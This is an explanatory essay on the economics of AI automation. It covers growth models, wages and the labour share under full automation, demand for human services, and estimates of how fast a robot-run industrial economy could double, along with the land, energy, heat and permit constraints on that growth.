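Trammell thinks this kind of delay followed by a jump could be common. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), he imagines a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. An AI learns to write the code. But if people take twice as long to debug code they didn't write, debugging fills the whole day and the AI saves no time. If the AI then learns to debug as well, it saves the whole day at once. Trammell says a study by Shen and Tamkin found basically this effect.

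His working paper *Workflows and Automation* extends the example to any cluster of tasks in which doing one makes a worker better at the others. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach the related conclusion that firms may have to automate several tasks together, so adoption can happen in jumps even while the technology improves smoothly.

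The email and video call that Pamela Mishkin described to Trammell were linked in the same way. In the Epoch AI interview, he says such links could make AI's effects on growth later and more sudden than task models predict. They could also make the effects larger in the end. A person can apply what they learned from one task to another, but only within one working life. A machine with a much larger memory could draw on millions of tasks at once, so it might do better than predicted by a model in which machines replace workers one task at a time.

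Trammell also doubts that work naturally divides into separate tasks. He notes that Zeira published his model in 1998, just after the American government released O*NET, a database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and he suspects that economists with different data would have built a different model. If he is right, b has no single correct value. For example, AI has automated half of the work if Mishkin's email and call count as two tasks, but none of it if they count as one. Jones and Tonetti's 81 percent also depends on how ChatGPT divided up the work.

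For this reason, a list of tasks that AI can already do may greatly exaggerate its present effect on output. But a small effect so far is also poor evidence that the next improvement will have a small effect, because it might let AI do the remaining tasks in a cluster.

### New goods as weak links

The models discussed so far have a fixed list of tasks, and Jones and Tonetti treat each new production method as a better way of doing an old task. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that when people can invent new goods, something like Baumol's cost disease could continue even after machines do all the work.

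His argument follows from how statisticians calculate growth in real GDP, the usual measure of an economy's output after inflation. They average the growth rates of all goods, weighting each good by its share of spending. In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, so food output and GDP both grow by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. Food output still grows by 5 percent, but people soon have almost all the food they want, so they spend more and more of their income on quartets, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Everyone is better off than without the quartets, even though measured growth is much lower.

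In a fully automated economy, one good after another could go through the same cycle. A new good is expensive at first and takes a small share of spending. As it gets cheaper, people buy so much more of it that its share rises. Once they have nearly as much as they want, its share falls again. At any time, most spending goes on goods in the middle of this cycle. Trammell's example is books. Anyone can open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

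He builds an extreme model to show how far this could go. Machines get better at making each good until, on a fixed date, it becomes free and unlimited. More advanced goods have later dates. The output of every good eventually explodes, but by then people spend nothing on it and have moved on to goods that are still costly. GDP grows at a constant rate throughout. The rate in the model is 400 percent a year, but that number is arbitrary because the model's unit of time is arbitrary.

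New goods can slow GDP growth only if their output grows more slowly than that of older goods during the years when people spend most on the new ones. Trammell argues that this could happen because inventing more kinds of goods spreads researchers more thinly, and because producers who learn by doing may learn slowly while they make only small quantities. But he acknowledges that output of some recent inventions, such as semiconductors, has grown faster than output of many old goods. His examples show that full automation does not guarantee explosive GDP growth, though they don't show that slow growth is likely. He still regards growth far above today's rate as the natural central case once machines do everything.

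In the capped economy, where machines can do only 90 percent of tasks, there is a limit to how much people can have. In Trammell's examples of new goods, people have more of everything, plus things that did not exist before. Only the measured growth rate is low, and banning string quartets would raise it. Trammell says it would be "absurd" to take such a case as proof that bottlenecks had prevented AI from having radical effects.

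He gives about a one in three chance to another possibility, that some good in fixed supply permanently holds back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, the human touch, raw materials and some aspects of government. Most of these would limit GDP only because rich people chose to spend their money on them, but production itself may depend on raw materials and government.

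## Wages and human work once machines can do everything

In the earlier example of an economy that can buy human-equivalent machines, output starts at $150,000 per worker, and the worker earns two thirds of that, or $100,000. Once a $50,000 machine can do the same job, the wage falls to about $38,000 and stays there while the economy grows by 13 percent a year. A $10,000 machine raises growth to 50 percent a year and cuts the wage to about $22,000. People can still find work in both cases, because hiring a person saves an employer the cost of a machine.

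Wages stay constant in this example while capital grows, so the labour share falls towards zero. The labour share also falls towards zero in most models of full automation, but wages rise in some and fall in others.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the long run of an economy with many kinds of work and skills. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. For physical jobs, he counts the energy that runs the machinery as part of computing power.

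Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if people or machines do more and more of it, or if its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods and advancing science. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and its price will not rise without limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

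The number of people is fixed in the model, so people alone cannot keep expanding any kind of work. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, its price would rise until computers were worth using, however much computing power the work took. Computers therefore eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. The price of supplementary work may never rise that far, so some of it may still be done only by people.

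For example, suppose 100 people do two kinds of work, bookkeeping and nursing, and output is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. Both are then bottlenecks. Without computers, 50 people do each job, output is 50 and everyone earns 0.5. Then computers learn both jobs. Replacing a bookkeeper takes 1 unit of computing power and replacing a nurse takes 4, so everybody goes into nursing, where a person saves the most computing power. Once the economy has at least 400 units of computing power, output is

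Y = (Q + 400)/4

where Q is computing power and the 100 people count as another 400 units. An extra unit adds a quarter to output, which is therefore its rental price. A nurse does the work of 4 units and earns 1.

| Computing power | Output | Wage per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

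Before automation, people and computing power could have been complements, each making the other more productive. After automation, their contributions are just added together, which is what Restrepo means by output becoming linear in computing power and labour. Wages double in this example and then stop rising, while output keeps growing. Wages can't keep rising in supplementary work either, because anyone whose pay rose above the cost of the computing power that could replace them would lose the job to a computer.

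The labour share could take a long time to get close to zero. Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, that capacity equals 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and it would need to grow at least 80,000-fold to match the world's eight billion people.

### What it costs to replace a worker

At those speeds, replacing one worker would take 10 to 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10^15 operations a second. Each chip rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so replacing a worker would cost between $27 and $2,740 an hour. With Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations a second, one chip would be enough, costing $2.74 an hour.

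Once software can do a person's work, wages converge on the cost of the chips needed to do the same work. No employer will pay a person more than that. If people cost less than the chips, employers will hire them instead and compete for them until their pay catches up.

The rental price of computing power would change too, so these figures are not a forecast of wages. If better software cut the computing power needed for every job to a tenth, each chip would do ten times as much work and rent for ten times as much, so the cost of replacing a worker would stay the same. A worker's pay falls when software improves more at that worker's job than at others. If replacing a nurse took 1 unit of computing power instead of 4, the wage in the example would fall from 1 back to 0.5.

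Better software may make chips more valuable. In a 2026 interview with Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that an H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. He said this was because smarter models make computing power more useful.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) dispute several assumptions, including that computing power grows without limit. They point out that the performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If the cost of automating a task falls too slowly, people may stop adding computing power before machines take over all bottleneck work.

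One of their examples is out of date. They cited the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI scored 16 percent and the average person 62 percent, as evidence that some skills might take enormous computing power, but newer models have since scored far higher. Their point about cost does not depend on this example, since a machine can pass a test and still be too expensive to employ.

Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that doubling all work doubles output. Rare minerals could limit production, and consumers do not buy twice as much of everything when their income doubles.

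### Whether workers gain or lose

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI. Suppose a few of them moved to a zone without AGI, where they produced things the old way and earned what they used to earn. A competitive economy already arranges its work to produce as much as possible, so the move could not raise total output. Before moving, the workers must therefore have been adding at least as much to output, and earning at least as much, as they would in the zone.

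The argument compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power. But workers already benefit from computers that do part of the work and leave the rest to people, so Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether full automation would make workers better off than they are now.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how large the loss could be. In its model, machines take on tasks in order of complexity, measured by the computing power each task requires. People earn more than machines as long as workers are scarce in the tasks that only people can do. In one illustration, machines can do ten times as much work as people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. Wages rise almost sevenfold until machines can do about four fifths of the tasks, then fall by about 85 percent, back to where they began, before automation is complete.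 Even after this fall, workers earn no less than they did without machines, which is consistent with Restrepo's argument.

If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, machines never master all of them, and wages can rise for ever. Whether they do depends on how fast automation proceeds compared with the growth of capital. Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values give these long-run results:

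| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Wage growth | Output growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% | falls to zero |
| 20% | none, after a collapse | 18% | falls to zero |

At 15 percent a year, workers get steadily richer while their share of income disappears. (Korinek and Suh write that the labour share goes to one in this case, but their growth rates imply that it goes to zero.) The parameters also imply that people save 56 percent of output in the long run, far more than they save now. If people saved less, capital would grow more slowly, and wages would collapse at a lower rate of automation.

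If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after five years. In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years. They also simulate a mixed case where machines take over many tasks quickly but a long tail of tasks is left to people. Wages then fall at first and begin to recover around year nine, when there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

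The complexity of tasks humans can do seems more likely to be limited than unlimited, because human brains have finite computing power. But society could still reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, after machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

The size of the collapse is much less certain than the mechanism. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh had no particular reason to hold one parameter fixed rather than another as machines became perfect substitutes for people. A different choice could produce almost any final wage.

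Wages could also fall suddenly or gradually. In Restrepo's model, they adjust gradually if software can already do the work but there aren't yet enough computers to run it. If there is plenty of computing power but the software isn't ready, a worker's pay drops at once when computers become able to do the last task that only people with that skill could do. Actual transitions may be messier. Imas told Patel that telephone companies took about 20 years to replace their operators, from 1920 to 1940, although the technology already existed, and that most operators moved into worse-paid work.

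### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage is a common reply to the fear that nobody will have a job. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates it with a master weaver who is better than an apprentice at everything, including winding bobbins. The apprentice winds the bobbins anyway, because the master's time is worth more at the loom. Similarly, if computers are better than people at both bookkeeping and nursing, people can still save more computing power by doing one job than by doing the other.

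Comparative advantage explains which work people would do, but it does not guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. Master weavers are scarce and take years to train, so it makes sense for them to weave and let others wind the bobbins. But owners of machines can keep building them until there are enough to do both jobs. Restrepo notes that when a small country trades with a very large one, the large country may produce both goods and set their prices. People would be in the small country's position. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work was often worth less than the cost of keeping a horse.

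Full automation could push wages towards zero if machines crowd the available land and other natural resources, leaving less for each worker to use. This is one of two ways Trammell describes. If those resources have a weight of 5 percent in output and technology otherwise stands still, a tenfold increase in the total work done by people and machines lowers wages by 11 percent. Halving wages would take a millionfold increase, so Trammell considers this effect weak at present. Korinek and Suh give natural resources a weight of 10 percent and are more pessimistic, because the scarcity also stops capital from growing while automation continues. In their model, wages peak after about ten years, even when the supply of complex tasks never runs out.

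Trammell's other mechanism can lower wages even when land is not scarce. Suppose capital can either produce goods by itself or serve as tools for people, and the owners of the tools receive a fixed one third of the value of what people produce with them. If capital becomes four times as productive by itself, its owners withdraw seven eighths of the tools, and wages fall by half. A zone without AGI, as in Restrepo's argument, would not protect these workers, because they would still need tools there and would have to pay the new, higher price for them. Wages rise instead if the technology that helps people improves as fast as the technology that replaces them.

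Incomes could rise even if wages fall. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to survive. They still expect most people to be much better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Someone who owns nothing would have little of this other income unless governments redistributed some of the gains. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing and see no obvious solution.

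### Services that people want from people

All these models assume that enough machines can replace people. Restrepo defends this assumption even for medicine, asking whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Few would, but Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample, because spectators pay to watch human beings struggle and win.

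The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, by its chief economist Adam Ozimek, gives more everyday examples of jobs that persist despite automation. Edwin Votey invented a self-playing piano in 1895, but hotels and bars still hire pianists. Over 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets that let diners order and pay for more than a decade, but there are still 1.9 million waiters.

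These examples show that demand for human service can survive a cheaper alternative, but they are little evidence of how large that demand could become. One reader of Ozimek's essay pointed out that the American population has grown more than fourfold since 1900 while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times, so there are now fewer musicians per person. The waiters are weaker evidence, because a tablet cannot bring food to the table. Ozimek accepts that competition from AI could reduce some people's pay below the least they would work for, and he proposes a wage subsidy.

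Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, makes the case for a much larger human sector, which he calls the relational sector. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. Such fields already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, roughly three in ten workers. Imas expects cheap machine-made goods to leave people with more to spend, and much of that money to go to relational services, much as spending moved from food to manufactured goods and then to services. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75 percent of such past shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices.

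Imas also has experimental evidence that people care who made something. Participants bid for art prints, knowing that some involved AI. When a print was the only copy, its value rose by 44 percent if it was human-made and by 21 percent if it was AI-generated. The experiment supports a preference for human work in art, but that preference may not carry over to physiotherapy.

The figure of 50 million is a poor guide to the sector's future size. Schools and hospitals employ people today mainly because machines cannot yet do the work, so their payrolls do not measure what customers would pay for a human once machines could do it. Imas acknowledges this gap, and told Patel that economists need to ask people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each part of it. For instance, a doctor's job might survive, even with machines doing everything else, if patients would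 pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis.

### How far the labour share could fall

Trammell shows in his Forethought essay that even a mild preference for human services could keep the labour share high. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services, and suppose people's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, human services can provide at most 1, and L stays at 1. The share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By then people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, so one more adds almost nothing to their satisfaction, while another concert adds as much as it did before.

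Trammell nonetheless expects the labour share to approach zero, mainly because he thinks machines would keep inventing new things to buy. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. People did get enough horses, but then they bought cars and telephones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

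Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector is far broader than performance. He also points to the very rich, who spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and personal service. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answers that this shows what people buy when they are richer than their contemporaries, not what everyone will buy once new goods exist. A rich person in medieval England might have hired many servants and entertainers, but that would not help predict how an American with the same purchasing power spends money today.

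Evidence from the recent past favours Trammell, though not conclusively. Joachim Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Yet labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer, because technology created new uses for capital faster than rising incomes increased demand for labour. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, but not that it will reach zero.

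The time human services take also limits demand for them. A live concert takes up an evening, and people give up more by going as machine-made entertainment improves. Trammell thinks some human services could have no customers even if they were free. Rich people could also spend on things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches, or on contests where each side tries to outspend the other, such as lawsuits and wars. If machines argue the cases and fight the wars, none of that spending goes to workers.

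A labour share above zero might still not help most people, because it could settle below 5 percent or go almost entirely to a few star performers.

If Imas is right, human services would also slow measured growth, as string quartets did in Trammell's earlier example. Suppose machine-made output grows by 30 percent a year and the quantity of human services stays fixed. GDP then grows by 27 percent if human services make up a tenth of spending, by 15 percent if they make up half and by 3 percent if they make up nine tenths. But GDP also includes investment in things like power stations, and few buyers would care whether humans built those. If new machines and buildings made up 40 percent of GDP and their production grew by 30 percent a year, GDP would still grow by 12 percent even if households spent all their money on one another's services.

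## How fast an automated economy could build more of itself

The growth formula sB − d treats all capital as if it were the same. In practice, a robot factory needs steel, power, machine tools and a building, all of which take other equipment to produce, and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. Estimating how fast a fully automated economy could grow therefore requires knowing how long all this equipment takes to make more of itself.

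### Two industries that build each other

Economists can get the necessary figures from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and AI Frontiers reports that his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

Suppose an economy without workers makes only steel and machines.

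- Making $1 of machines uses up 40 cents of steel.
- Producing $1 of steel a year takes $2.50 worth of machines.
- Producing $1 of machines a year takes $1 worth of machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

In a simple example, an automated economy starts with $200 worth of machines, half in steel mills and half in machine shops. Each year, the mills produce $40 worth of steel, exactly what the shops need to make $100 worth of new machines. Of these, $20 worth replace worn-out machines and $80 worth add to the stock. The stock therefore grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years.

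Growth depends on how the machines are divided between the mills and the shops. If three quarters were in the mills, the shops could make only $50 of machines a year, and the stock would grow by 15 percent. If three quarters were in the shops, the shops would run short of steel, and growth would again be 15 percent. Poorer ore would also slow growth. If it doubled the equipment needed to make steel, growth could be no higher than 23 percent, even with the best split.

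With hundreds of industries, the condition to solve is

x = Ux + Rx + gCx

Here x lists the output of every industry. U gives the goods that each dollar of output uses up, R the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and C the equipment and buildings that each dollar of yearly output requires. Only one value of g lets every industry have positive output and grow at the same rate, and it is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine described earlier, also worked out how to find this maximum.

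### A doubling time of about a year

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) applies this method to 2017 data on 398 American industries. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, also wrote the AI Frontiers article. He assumes that robots and computers replace every worker but that nobody invents anything else, so each industry keeps using its 2017 methods. He sets the cost of a robot body at $30,000, uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and leaves out foreign trade. At first he also assumes that nobody consumes anything, so all output goes into expansion.

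The table shows how the doubling time changes as he adds costs one after another.

| Costs included so far | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mines and wells that need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in building and installing | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
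| Consumption, from a standard model of saving | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Replacing workers is a small part of the cost. Robot factories and data centres together make up less than 2 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and matching a worker took ten times as much computing, output would still double in 2.1 years at today's operating hours. Heavy industry limits growth far more. Construction has to expand from under 5 percent of output to nearly 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent.

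These figures measure physical output, such as tonnes of metal and numbers of machines. Binder doesn't convert them into GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. His result is therefore compatible with slow GDP growth if people spend most of their money on one another's services. It also doesn't require machines to do everything, since an economy can double its steel mills without automating doctors or babysitters.

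Even heavy industry could keep growing for a while if people still had to do a few of its tasks. AI Frontiers argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The weak-link formula gives the same result in its strictest form, where no task can replace another, if every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks. Doublings beyond that would need better automation.

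Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long shifting to the right mix would take if people kept consuming as much as they do now. Machinery output could double within months because it starts from a low level. Power generation is already large and needs a lot of equipment, so its first doubling would take 4.3 years at today's operating hours, or 2.4 years with plants running around the clock. The second doubling would take another 1.9 or 1.4 years, respectively. If construction took an extra half-year and half of output went into investment, power generation's first doubling would take 4.3 years even with plants running around the clock.

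Binder thinks different production methods could speed up growth. Over the past seventy years, American manufacturers have saved labour by using more machinery, so a dollar of output now requires more capital. If robots were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little equipment would be a good design again. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines old methods with cuts such as removing offices, and gets doubling times of four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the first because it mixes production methods from different decades and assumes that firms could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

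### Construction time and scarce parts

A factory produces nothing while it is half built. Suppose capital could produce a fraction r of its own value in new capital each year, but new capital started work only after a delay of T years. The growth rate would then satisfy

g = r e^(−gT)

With r at 0.8, the economy doubles in 10 months if there is no delay, in 17 months if the delay is one year and in 22 months if it is two. Delays matter more as capital gets more productive. Doubling r to 1.6 would halve the doubling time to 5 months without a delay, but would only reduce it from 22 months to 15 with a two-year delay.

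Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually. In Binder's model, delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment lengthen the doubling time to about 18 months if plants run around the clock. Construction time is therefore only a weak objection to doubling in two years, though it is a serious one to doubling in a few months.

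Some readers of the series were more worried about chips. Chip factories are hard to expand quickly, especially those that depend on the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip-making capacity. He added that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

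An input-output table treats all the products of an industry as one good, so it can miss a shortage of a single part. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives the example of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints. Their supply currently limits the production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise that limit as demand grows. Shortages like this could add years to the start of an expansion, but they would limit growth permanently only if nobody could make more of the part or design around it.

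Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it online commented, fairly, that Binder's analyses show such an expansion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The calculation gives the speed that the equipment would allow, but doesn't establish whether machines will be able to run that equipment without people or whether owners will want to expand so fast.

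### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar starting speed with much simpler arithmetic. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, they would take about two years to add as much value as their capital was worth. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation and better management by AI to shorten this to about a year.

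Their second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works three times as many hours as a manual worker earning about $40,000 a year and, under expert direction, is twice as productive, so it earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. But to expand that fast, robot makers would have to build new factories in weeks. Allowing for this, and for cheaper engineering and management, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year. They are less sure than this suggests, because the same appendix ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years".

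The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Both calculations compare the output of today's factories with the value of their equipment, so both would be wrong if factories could not run as well without people.

Davidson and Hadshar disagree more with Binder about what AI could do before robots are ready. They think AI systems directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, including a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling as office workers move into manual jobs. Binder's figures imply that better management would bring far less than a threefold gain. A leading plant gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than an average one, and he estimates that AI could remove only about a third of the differences between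 plants. He attributes the rest to location, pricing and measurement errors.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Judging from other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would double infinitely many times within six years, so something would have to slow the expansion before then.

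Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for the limit and suggest that robots might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. Fruit flies are weak evidence here, because they don't have to build chip factories to reproduce. The most aggressive extrapolation has robots doubling in less than a second, which shows how unreliable learning curves become when extended across a billionfold increase in production.

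### When an input cannot grow

All these estimates assume that the economy can make more of every important input, which isn't true of land. Growth slowed only gradually in the earlier example where land had a weight of 5 percent, but that example assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and capital.

Let K be the amount of capital, and measure K, land and output so that all three start at 1. In the earlier example, output is then

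Y = K^0.95

If landowners initially receive the same 5 percent of income but the elasticity is one half, output is

Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05)

At first the two formulas give almost the same result. But as K grows, output can rise without limit under the first, while under the second it can't exceed 20 times its starting level. If each year producers add new capital equal to 110 percent of output and 10 percent of existing capital wears out, capital doubles in the first year.

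| Elasticity between capital and land | Output growth in year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 81% | 68% | 350 times |
| 0.5 | 90% | 29% | 4% | 16 times |
| 0.2 | 74% | under 1% | under 1% | 2 times |

Landowners start with 5 percent of income in all three cases, but their later share depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1 it stays at 5 percent, while at one half it reaches 79 percent after ten years. A small share today therefore does not show that land will stay unimportant, and rapidly rising rents would be an early sign that land was holding growth back.

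Producers can also change how much they depend on land. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson that attributes much of the growth in Britain's Industrial Revolution to production becoming less dependent on land. Coal, for instance, provided heat that would otherwise have required woodland. This is encouraging evidence that producers can find substitutes for land, but Britain had generations to make the change.

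### Minerals and energy

Binder's figures for metals suggest that substitution would be fairly easy. Iron is so plentiful that even an economy ten times as large would need at most 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne. Copper is harder to supply. The average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 but only about 0.5 percent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take about as much copper as has ever been mined. In an economy ten times as large, miners would be close to mining ore with only 0.1 percent copper. Below that level, the copper is mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

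But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. It already carries the current in most overhead power lines, and motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large. Binder finds that declining metal ores would cut the maximum growth rate by only about 2 percentage points, from 79. (These are continuously compounded rates, and 79 percent corresponds to doubling in a little under 11 months.)

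Energy is a tighter constraint. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected in 2030, would raise the doubling time from just under 11 months to about 18. Nuclear power would raise it to nearly 17. The solar figure is optimistic because four hours of storage would not keep factories running through a winter night.

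According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, power is so important because a solar plant takes time to generate the energy needed to build another one. This limits how fast solar power can expand, however cheap everything else becomes. Binder estimates that this takes 1.6 years with today's solar technology, counting the energy used throughout the supply chain.

Binder then designs a thinner system to last one year instead of 25. Including the factories that make it, this system could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder leaves open whether chips and complex machinery could expand nearly as fast. The design shows that energy payback is not a permanent barrier to doubling within a year, but it is a poor basis for predicting growth in the first decade.

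Heat could become a problem even if energy is plentiful, because converting energy inevitably produces waste heat (Balbi and Lingam 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*). The world uses about 18 trillion watts, which adds 0.035 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Using a hundred times as much energy would add 3.5 watts per square metre, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Davidson and Hadshar warn that the planet would become uninhabitable if people produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun, but serious warming would begin at less than a fiftieth of that amount. The problem applies mainly to nuclear and fossil energy, because sunlight that falls on a solar panel would mostly have become heat anyway, although a dark panel absorbs more of it than pale ground does.

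### How high and how fast

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that physical resources must eventually stop output from growing, but their argument depends on whether this would happen soon enough to prevent growth of 30 percent a year. They note that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and they put the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 1,000 times the energy people use. Both figures leave room for output to grow dozens of times over, even if each unit always needs as much land and energy as it does now.

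An economy with a limit on its output can therefore still grow very fast until it gets close to that limit. The table shows how many years it would take to reach three such limits, assuming that land and energy use rise in proportion to output. The solar limit is Binder's estimate for panels covering all land, and the heat limit is the hundredfold increase described above.

| Limit | Room to grow | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if output doubles annually |
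|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitable land | 67-fold | 142 | 16 | 6 |
| Waste heat from nuclear or fossil energy | 100-fold | 156 | 18 | 7 |
| Solar power from all land | 330-fold | 196 | 22 | 8 |

At today's growth rate, the economy would not reach these limits until the distant future. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within a decade, unless it learned to use less land and energy or expanded beyond the Earth. In practice, growth would slow before then, because people would not cover all farmland with solar panels. The limits do not rule out explosive growth in the next few decades, but they make it unlikely to last for many decades on this planet.

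Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages are unlikely to stop the expansion because no resource shortage has ever capped economic growth. People have always found substitutes, better mines or more efficient methods, but they did so while output was growing by a few percent a year. An economy that doubles annually would have to find them much sooner, though it would also have far more machine workers looking.

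Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the chance that a new bottleneck will appear before growth becomes ten times faster than it is now. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and they count one new bottleneck over that period, the slow growth of the human population. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 percent chance, though one past case is very little evidence. They settle on a lower probability, partly because capital and labour account for so much of production today.

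They still concede that the evidence on specific resources is ambiguous. They say growth would probably speed up after full automation, but the acceleration could be short and end before growth reached 30 percent a year. They also consider whether people can add physical capital fast enough. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, with single years near 15 percent, so explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as China's best years. They think AI could help close that gap.

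### Permits

Governments could slow construction far more than concrete and steel do. Long waits for permits do less damage if firms can apply early, but an industry that doubles every year and waits four years for approval would have to apply for sixteen times as much construction as it is starting now. A limit on the number of permits would be worse. If officials allowed only as many new factories each year as existed at the start, the number of factories would grow by 100 percent in the first year but only 10 percent in the tenth.

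According to Forethought's summary of the podcast interview, roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. Binder's published estimates offer little support for this, because his scenario for AI-run construction removes all the time taken by regulation.

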